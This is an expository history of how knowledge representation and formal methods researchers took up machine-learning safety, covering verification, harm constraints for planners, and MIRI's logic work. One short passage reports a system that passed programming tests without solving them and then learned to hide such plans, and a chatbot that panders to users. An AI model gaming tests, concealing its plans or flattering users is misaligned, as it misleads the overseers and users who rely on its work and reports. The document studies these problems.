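# How the knowledge representation and formal methods communities engaged with machine learning safety

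## What the three fields study and how influence between them can be traced

Knowledge representation and formal methods are two branches of computer science based on logic. Knowledge representation (KR) is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how to store knowledge as explicit symbolic statements and draw conclusions from them. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets the specification. Machine learning safety, a younger field, studies how to prevent harm from systems that learn their behaviour from data. All three deal with some version of the problem of how to state what a machine should do and make sure that it does it. People in the two older fields were writing about that problem well before machine learning safety had a name, but contact between the groups has been patchy. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural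 Network Verification*, described verification and neural networks as two areas with "almost no bridges connecting them, until very recently".

### Knowledge representation

A KR system is built around a knowledge base, a collection of symbolic statements about some domain. Separate procedures perform inference, deriving statements that the knowledge base contains only implicitly. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) stress this separation in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a manifesto from a 2022 workshop at the Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany. The statements describe the domain without specifying how to use them, so an engineer can correct a false statement without changing the procedures. The system can also justify a conclusion by listing the statements and steps that led to it. A neural network, whose knowledge is stored in millions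 of numbers, does not normally allow this kind of correction or justification.

Ordinary logic is monotone, which means that if a conclusion follows from a set of statements, it still follows after more statements are added. This makes it awkward for everyday knowledge, because people take conclusions back when they learn more. Someone who knows that birds usually fly and is told that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. KR researchers call this non-monotonic reasoning, and they have designed a family of logics for it since the late 1970s. In the Tweety case, the rule "birds usually fly" conflicts with the rule "penguins usually don't fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a common way to resolve such conflicts, in which the rule about the narrower class wins. Here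 that is the rule about penguins, because penguins are one kind of bird.

The logics differ in how they justify the original guess. Under the closed world assumption, a simple fact counts as false if the system cannot show it to be true. A travel agent reasons this way when concluding that no direct flight exists because the flight database lists none. Default logic adds rules that apply only while they pass a consistency test. Circumscription makes the set of exceptions as small as the facts allow, so it treats Tweety the bird as able to fly until some statement forces the opposite conclusion.

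Delgrande and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning over a knowledge base is often computationally hard, that somebody has to acquire and structure the knowledge, and that arguably nobody yet knows how to fully represent even the sentences about birds and penguins. They also admit that progress in KR has not kept pace with machine learning, but they still hold that explicit representations are essential to any general theory of intelligence. Brian Smith formulated a strong version of that view, the KR hypothesis, according to which any intelligent system must contain structures that an outsider can read as statements of its knowledge and that play a causal part in its behaviour. Researchers on neural networks have tended to disagree, and the manifesto does not settle the question.

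### Formal methods

Formal methods began with ordinary programs. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved one small claim for each instruction and then combined the claims. Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur turned this style of argument into a general method in the late 1960s. Applying formal methods requires a mathematical model of the system, a specification, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. For a system that acts in the world, the model has to include the surroundings, such as the other cars on a road.

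Many specifications consist of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, a program adds 1 to x, the precondition is that x is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The program violates this specification because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. Verification researchers call such an input a counterexample.

Model checking, one of several families of verification tools, explores every state a model can reach and automatically compares the model's behaviour with the specification. It works mainly on finite models. Each added component multiplies the number of states, so someone has to build a simplified model of a large system before checking it.

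*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes theorem proving as a method in which a user creates a proof that the system satisfies its requirements and a trusted program, the proof assistant, checks it. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) points out that theorem proving has an advantage over model checking because it can handle infinite state spaces. However, theorem proving has traditionally required a lot of skilled human work.

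Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, analyzes a program by running it on descriptions of sets of values, such as "x lies between 0 and 1", instead of on the values themselves. The descriptions cover everything the program can do and usually more. This allows the analysis to be automatic and always finish, but it can also lead to reports of errors that never occur.

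Specifications often concern what happens over time, and a standard language for these is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. An LTL formula combines simple statements, each true or false at a given moment, using "not", "and" and "or" and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write a warehouse robot's task as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", where g is the target location, o is an obstacle, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The Penn ASSET Center's project page of the same name gives a kitchen version: always not spill, and eventually cooked pasta.

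In the warehouse formula, a single collision permanently violates "Always ¬o", and an engineer can identify when it happened. No finite stretch of behaviour violates "Eventually g", because the robot might still arrive. Formal methods researchers call the first kind of rule a safety property and the second a liveness property.

A verification method is sound if whatever it proves is true in the mathematical model it uses, and complete if it can, given enough time, settle every question of its kind. KR also applies these terms to inference, where a sound procedure derives only true conclusions from true premises and a complete one derives all of them. Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide precisely, for every program, whether it is correct. A designer therefore has to give up full automation, restrict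 the class of programs, or accept incompleteness.

Abstract interpretation is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove properties that are true. Suppose a program computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that the result lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5, although the result is always 0. Such a false alarm may take someone an afternoon to investigate. An unsound tool could approve a faulty program, which is far worse, so standards for aircraft software require soundness. The same priorities carried over to neural networks. Every verifier surveyed in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) is sound, but only some are complete.

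Even a sound proof applies only to a model of the system. Urban and Miné note that the guarantees of model checking concern "the model, not the original system", and the same is true of other kinds of verification. A verifier may treat numbers as exact where the chip rounds them, or assume that no two parts of a program write to the same memory. Closing such gaps takes a lot of work. For aircraft software, engineers use Frama-C to prove individual functions correct on the assumption that no invalid memory access or arithmetic overflow occurs. Astrée then checks that assumption across the whole program, and CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, extends these results to the code that the aircraft runs.

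Even then, the specification itself may be wrong, and a proof shows only that the system meets it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes such verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

### Machine learning safety

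A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear operation. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The smallest network in Albarghouthi's book computes max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 1 gives 3, and an input of −2 gives 0, because 2x + 1 is then negative. Large networks chain enormous numbers of such units. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

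The resulting function is explicit, so in principle one can prove things about it, but there is no statement of what it should compute. Albarghouthi considers a full correctness proof of Turing's kind unrealistic for image recognition or translation, since nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. One can still prove selected properties, for instance that a collision-avoidance network steers the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Choosing those properties takes an expert in the application, and Albarghouthi is among those in the verification community who argue that specification is harder than verification.

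For agents that learn by trial and error, researchers use a different model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm starts without the transition probabilities and has to find a good policy from experience.

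Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function fails to capture what its designer wanted. A four-state MDP from Jothimurugan and colleagues shows that this can happen even in a very small problem. The designer wants the agent to get from state s0 to state s1, and gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in s1. Action a1 leads immediately to either s1 or a dead end, with equal probability. Action a2 leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to s1 with a small probability ε at each step. Action a2 serves the designer's goal better, because the agent is certain to reach s1 eventually. But when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the expected discounted reward is 4.5 for a1 and about 0.74 for a2, so an agent that learns perfectly will choose a1.

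The LTL rule "Eventually s1" ranks the two actions in the opposite order. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a 2021 theorem by Rajeev Alur and co-authors that generalises this example. When the transition probabilities are unknown, there are logical specifications that no discounted reward function can replace without changing which policy is best. But a tiny change in the transition probabilities can reverse which policy best satisfies "Eventually s1", so no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance. Discounted rewards do allow such guarantees. Adding a time limit to the rule solves this problem and is often acceptable in practice.

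Examples from language models are less clear-cut. Song and colleagues note that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. They also describe a system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, passing the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid planning such exploits, it learned to obscure its plans. Researchers call the exploitation of flaws in a reward function reward hacking. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), most recorded examples have been unintended but benign.

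Reward misspecification is part of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure about the purpose they put into a machine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines robustness, a separate property, as stable performance under disturbances, attacks and changed conditions, and calls it often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly stable. A chatbot that flatters every user however they phrase the question is also stable, but it is misaligned.

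Local robustness is the property that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes a network's decision. It has a short mathematical definition that a verifier can work with. Alignment, by contrast, has many definitions, and Song and colleagues observe that they are not all compatible.

### Evidence of influence

Citations, shared authors, shared venues and shared funding are all evidence that one field influenced another, but some are stronger evidence than others. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, and the surrounding text shows whether the author used it. Jothimurugan and colleagues, who include the prominent verification researcher Alur, cite machine learning safety papers on reward design in their opening paragraph and build their argument on that problem. Their paper appeared at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine learning with logic, and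 the proceedings were published in a machine learning series. Together, these details are strong evidence of influence. Song and colleagues quote the planning researcher Daniel Weld on the need for credible means of making autonomous agents safe, but they use the quotation as a motto and take no method from it. An author who works in two fields can carry an idea from one to the other without citing anything. A shared venue or grant is weaker evidence, since it shows only that people had an opportunity, and perhaps a reason, to learn from each other.

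Borrowing means that later work took a definition, technique or tool from earlier work through some chain of reading, people or software. In independent reinvention, the same idea appears twice without such a chain. This can happen even within one field, as when Clarke and Emerson and, separately, Queille and Sifakis invented model checking in the 1980s, according to Urban and Miné. Similarity between two proposals cannot establish whether one borrowed from the other, and a missing citation does not prove ignorance of the earlier work. Two lines of work may also share a source. Albarghouthi, for example, finds early forms of both program proofs and neural networks in papers that Turing wrote within two years of each other. Shared vocabulary is the weakest evidence of influence. A "safety property" in LTL need not concern harm, and "robust" can refer to small changes in an image or in the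 transition probabilities of an MDP. A claim of borrowing therefore needs a datable link between the two works, and the strength of a claim of reinvention depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for such a link.

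## Safety in planning and expert systems, 1969 to 2001

Knowledge representation researchers were already borrowing from program verification in 1969. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described a "reasoning program" that looks for a strategy, proves that the strategy will achieve its goal and then carries it out. To get such proofs, they wrote strategies as computer programs and applied a method that Zohar Manna had recently developed for proving programs correct. In their example, John leaves his office, walks 17 blocks south, turns right and keeps walking until a street sign reads "Chestnut Street". The method turns this strategy into a single logical sentence, and proving that sentence shows that the walk ends and that it ends at John's home. The proof needs facts about geography, including that Chestnut Street is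 a finite number of blocks away.

McCarthy and Hayes also considered using simulated natural selection to evolve intelligent programs. They thought this was dangerous because the designer would not understand the resulting program and it "might get out of control".

### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

The notation in the 1969 paper, the situation calculus, describes the world as a series of situations, each of which is the complete state of the universe at one instant. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p takes action σ in situation s.

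McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. They wrote down what appeared to be all the premises. The caller has a phone book and a telephone, the book lists the other person, and the other person is at home. Looking up a number tells the caller what it is, and dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because the premises did not rule out the caller's telephone disappearing, or the other person leaving home, while the caller reads the phone book. They had to add a premise that looking up a number does not change whether the caller has a telephone or whether the other person is at home.

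McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) describes the frame problem as that of "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change". With n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write mn statements about what does not change, so 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could require 100,000 of them. One remedy in the 1969 paper was to list the fluents that each action changes and presume that all others stay the same. Planning programs came to rely on similar conventions. Such a convention saves a lot of writing, but an agent whose list omits a fluent that the action changes will wrongly predict that it stays the same.

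The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes gave some ways a phone call could fail. The phone book page might be missing, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the number, or the phone system might be out of order. A designer can add a condition to exclude each of these, but can always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes did not yet use the name, but they considered the problem important for AI. They suggested an operator, "normally", which would let a program conclude that the call would probably succeed unless it had been told otherwise. The operator was an early version of non-monotonic reasoning, and they warned that it might prove useless.

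Later researchers added the ramification problem, which concerns indirect effects. Suppose that block A stands on block B and a robot moves A elsewhere. Block B is now clear, although the robot did nothing to it. A program can infer this from a general law, "a block is clear when nothing is on it", but it must work out the consequences of every such law after every action. Alternatively, the designer can omit general laws and list every direct and indirect change for each action. This makes planning easier, but the agent will not account for consequences the designer overlooked.

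### Assurance for expert systems

By the 1980s companies and governments were using expert systems, programs that apply explicit knowledge, often hundreds of "if-then" rules, to tasks such as medical diagnosis. NASA was interested in similar programs that would diagnose faults and help pilots plan in airline cockpits, and it commissioned the research institute SRI International to report on how to establish that such software is good enough. Rushby, a formal methods researcher, examined knowledge representation systems at length in the resulting report, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988).

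Verification needs a specification, and Rushby found that expert systems generally had none. Their developers added rules until the program seemed to work. Almost any diagnosis of a patient or an engine could look reasonable at the time, and an error might be discovered only when someone performed an autopsy or took the engine apart. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes, who described a "vicious circle" in which nobody required verification because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it.

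Rushby proposed dividing the specification into desired competency, meaning how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, meaning how badly it may perform. Desired competency may be impossible to define except by comparison with human experts, but minimum competency is often easier to state. For example, an SRI system called AALPS planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, but the aircraft had to remain balanced at every stage of unloading, including parachute drops in flight. A second program could check this for each plan. A proof about AALPS itself, if feasible, would show that all its plans met the requirement. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), Rushby described "how badly can it fail?" as the important question about deploying many systems.

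Rushby illustrated such a proof with three rules from a textbook expert system that packs groceries, asking whether they could ever load a bag to 30 pounds, the weight at which it breaks. A bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items, 24 small items or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds, and medium and small items at most 2. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10^77 runs, so Rushby used induction instead. An empty bag is safe, so it is enough to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rule for large items adds one only to a bag with at most five large items, which gives at most 24 pounds. The rule for medium items also gives at most 24 pounds. But the rule for small items allows a fifteenth small item in a bag that already weighs 28 pounds, which breaks the bag. Preventing this requires either stronger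 bags or a stricter rule.

Rushby was less impressed by the existing tools for checking rules. Most compared rules two at a time, so they could miss the conflict among the four rules "P or Q implies A", "Q or R implies B", "A implies D" and "B implies not D". No two of these look contradictory, but when Q is true the system concludes both D and not D. Soundness was also a problem, because the programs that applied the rules often took shortcuts for speed. A proof that treated the rules as ordinary logic might therefore not hold for the running system.

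Rushby thought that the deeper flaw lay in collecting rules of thumb without an underlying model. He cited Pearce's comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. An engineer wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A rule checker found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of how the power supply works. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 faults, and development took half as long. Although the test covered only 14 faults, Rushby recommended that critical applications abandon all rule-based systems whose rules have no causal model behind them.

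Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) followed this with a formal definition of consistency for expert systems. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, later described efforts at IBM and NASA to improve how engineers verify such systems. The two SRI reports covered programs whose knowledge people had written down, mostly programs that gave advice, and did not deal with learning. Rushby recorded the folklore that users either ignore an advisory system or rely on it completely, which in effect puts it in control.

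### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, were concerned with agents that act for themselves. The title refers to a rule from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They asked four questions:

1. How should one formalise the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
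3. What should an agent do when it cannot reach its goal without causing harm?
4. When should an agent step in to stop people from harming themselves?

Two scenarios illustrate the problem of an agent that achieves the goal it was given but causes harm. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steam roller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software robot, or "softbot", told to bring disk use below 90%, does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

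Weld and Etzioni considered several existing approaches. A utility function, which ranks states of the world by desirability, can represent harm, but the agent may then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless is also computationally intractable. Engineers could build safe behavior into a simple reactive agent, but they would have to redo the work for each goal and each user's idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni chose a more limited language that an ordinary planner could handle.

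They worked in classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, only the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. They also banned general laws and required each action description to list everything the action changes, which avoids the ramification problem.

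The first of their two constraints is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the jth action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In other words, whatever instances of C hold at the start must hold after every step. The agent does not have to make C true where it was already false. If C says that all of a user's files are private and one file is public at the start, the agent may leave that file public but must not expose any others. This has a technical advantage. Checking whether ordinary behavioural constraints are consistent with each other is undecidable, but dont-disturb constraints can never conflict, since an agent that does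 nothing satisfies them all.

The second constraint, restore(C), is about cleaning up. It applies only to the final state Wₙ, and the goal G can override it:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

An agent with the constraint restore(compressed(f)) may uncompress files while it works, but should compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the agent's goals and the goals above restore. An agent told to free disk space must therefore refuse if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

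To enforce dont-disturb, the planner tests each action before adding it to a plan. For each effect E of the action and each constraint C, the function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would make C false. For example, if the effect is "not P" and the constraint protects "P or Q", the function returns "not Q". If a violation is possible, the planner has four options. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true in the initial state, because the action then makes no difference. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can confront the threat by ensuring that the condition is false when the action takes place. It can evade the threat by ensuring that C still holds afterwards. Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another.

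In the disk example, the constraint is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which protects anything that exists as a file or has a copy on tape. The agent has to reduce disk use and considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the violation function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". Disavowal fails because the file exists at the start. Confrontation fails because the command deletes the file unconditionally. That leaves evasion, for which the planner adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape, and refusal, after which it has to find some other way to free space. Either way, the user keeps the document.

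Each test is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The tests' impact on total planning time is harder to predict, because ruling out actions can shorten the search or make it much longer, possibly endless.

For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess. It then adds a clean-up goal for each mess and abandons any that it cannot achieve. Cleaning can itself make a mess, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner tests the cleaning actions too. The procedure can miss a tidy solution if the first phase picks a messy action where a clean one would have worked. Weld and Etzioni did not see this happen in the cases they tried. They thought this was because people have made many environments easy to tidy, for instance by giving the "compress" command an inverse.

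Weld and Etzioni only sketched an answer to the fourth question. A constraint could name the agents it applies to, so that a softbot would also clean up after a user called Sam and try to stop Sam from violating safety constraints. But the softbot does not know what Sam is trying to do or when Sam has finished, and Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work. They had no efficient way to limit resource use, since finding the plan that uses the fewest resources can require examining every plan. They did not claim that their two constraints were the right way to represent harm. They thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

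The safety test also depends on the action descriptions. If a command overwrites a second file and its description omits this, the violation function detects no violation and the planner approves the command. The paper assumes there are no such omissions, but a designer cannot rule them out in practice. Someone also has to think of each thing worth protecting. From 2016, researchers working on learning agents tried to reduce that burden with general penalties for side effects.

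### Replies that brought in uncertainty and learning

In 2001 David Pynadath and Milind Tambe dropped the assumption that actions have predictable results, and replaced the classical planner with a Markov decision process. Their agents used it for adjustable autonomy, deciding when to act alone and when to hand a decision to a person. An agent that maximises expected reward may accept a small risk of a serious mistake if the likely benefit is large enough. Pynadath and Tambe therefore introduced four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour regardless of the rewards. They modified the standard algorithm for computing a policy to respect these constraints, and proved the new algorithm correct.

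This version was used in Electric Elves, a system of agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its everyday activities for more than six months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the agents made many thousands of decisions about autonomy, which the developers judged consistently sensible. Users could add constraints to prevent or ensure particular actions. The guarantee is proved for a model, so it may fail in practice if the model gives the wrong probabilities or omits a state.

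Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied agents that change their own plans. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), she pointed out that Asimov's law is far too general to implement, and replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file". Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata, which consist of a limited number of states and the transitions between them. A model checker verifies a plan before the agent starts work. The agent then adapts the plan by small mutations, any of which might break a property that the checker has verified.

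Gordon's main example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and delivers them to a second rover, which carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. One property to be checked is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. Each machine has a very simple plan, but a model checker has to combine the three plans to check these properties. Combining them multiplies the number of states, which is a serious problem if the agents have to recheck their plans while working.

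Some changes to a plan need no recheck. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Every sequence of actions that the new plan allows was already possible under the old one, so a property that held for all the old sequences still holds. Adding a transition is riskier because it can open a route to a state that the agent could not reach before. Moving a condition from one transition to another out of the same state falls between these cases. If the second transition already existed, the agent can reach no new states and a rule of the form "never do X" still holds, but there is no such guarantee if the change creates the second transition.

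For the changes that did need a recheck, Gordon developed algorithms that examine only the affected part of the plan. The best ran up to half a billion times faster than a full recheck. That figure is for plans represented as automata, where one can identify the transition that changed. Training a neural network typically changes a large share of its weights at once, so neither the list of safe changes nor the local recheck applies directly. Gordon also left open how an agent should repair a plan that fails the check.

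Both replies are clear cases of borrowing in the sense used in the previous section. Gordon quotes the call to arms and says her paper addresses it, and Pynadath and Tambe describe their work as a response to it.

### Why the work faded

The work continued after 2001. Researchers met at the FAABS workshops on formal methods for software agents. Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues applied Asimov's laws to teams of humans and agents in *Asimovian Multiagents*, and a 2009 volume on multiagent safety reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper. But the literature was small, and the researchers who later developed machine learning safety did not start from its planners or from the rule checkers for expert systems.

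The papers document several obstacles. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their method required a static world and complete information. Model checking required too much computation as the number of agents and states grew. Expert systems lacked specifications, and few customers asked for verification. These obstacles made the methods hard to extend or sell, but any explanation of why researchers stopped trying is conjecture.

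One plausible explanation is that the technology changed. Weld and Etzioni's test needs a list of each action's effects, which learned systems usually lack. This explanation is incomplete, because Pynadath and Tambe had already moved the constraints into Markov decision processes, the model that reinforcement learning uses. The problem may also have seemed less urgent. Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents without a credible means of making them safe, but in the 1990s few people had an agent that could do much damage. The softbot was a research project, and Electric Elves helped with office routine. Obscure venues are unlikely to be the reason, since Weld and Etzioni presented their paper at the US National Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Gordon published hers in a general AI journal.

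## Logic in early alignment research and the joint agenda of 2015

In the 2010s another group of researchers began to apply logic to AI safety, starting from mathematical logic instead of planning. Most of them worked at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was concerned about AI systems that might redesign themselves until they far surpassed people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. Under "highly reliable agent designs", it listed realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. MIRI said it concentrated on formal foundations because little was known about how to design such systems.

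### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treated self-modification as a case of one agent building another. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

In a simple version of the problem, an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor may be more intelligent or meet situations that nobody has foreseen, so the first agent cannot check its future actions one by one. It needs a general argument that all the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when T proves the action safe. The argument depends on T being right whenever it proves an action safe, which T cannot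 prove about itself.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

According to the theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. This may be surprising, because the formula means only that φ is true if T proves it.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. If T proves □φ → φ, then the system formed by adding "not φ" to T as an axiom proves that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when this enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

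For the agent, φ is the statement that some action b is safe. The agent can prove "if T proves b safe, then b is safe" only if it can already prove b safe, so it must still check the successor's actions one by one. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound. But each generation of an agent meant to improve itself would then have to reason with a weaker system than the one before.

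Giving agents more trust in their successors can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose an agent must press a button but can do so on any day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so today's version can leave it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

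### Logical uncertainty and induction

An agent that relies on proofs also needs some way to judge mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the program can still be unsure of its output, but can resolve the doubt just by thinking longer. The paper calls this logical uncertainty, as opposed to uncertainty about facts such as the result of a coin toss.

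Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a digit it has not yet calculated. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because any statement implies a true statement of arithmetic. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

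Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% that day. A deductive process slowly publishes theorems, and traders buy and sell according to strategies that a polynomial-time algorithm can generate. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

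The digits of π show how the criterion works. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for a share in "the nth digit is a 7", even though only about a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient method predicts which. A trader who keeps selling these shares will make about 20 cents on each, on average, and can limit the risk by trading in small amounts. The market can avoid this exploitation only if its price approaches 10 cents.

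Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It simulates more and more traders and sets prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. They also proved that many properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion alone. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it can learn patterns in mathematical truths long before the deductive process confirms them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this work the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

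Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources, does not choose which questions to work on, and offers guarantees only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It was valuable because it showed that one criterion could bring together requirements that logicians and philosophers had proposed separately since at least 1950. One came from Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, in which a person who knows something also knows that she knows it. This borrowing is documented, and knowledge representation draws on the same tradition. The work could also have influenced researchers in that tradition, since Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at TARK, a long-running conference on reasoning about knowledge.

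Probabilities may also offer a way around the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some results on that basis. In their simplest theorem, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided its expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent hardly needs to reason about its later self. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they had to assume that its choices never conflict in a way that self-modification could repair. They write that such theorems still have "a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice.

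### Reflection in the HOL proof assistant

MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle led to a rare direct collaboration with a formal methods researcher. Fallenstein, who was at MIRI, worked with Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge, who had already helped to formalise higher-order logic (HOL) inside itself. Their paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), used the HOL4 proof assistant. They presented it at a conference on interactive theorem proving.

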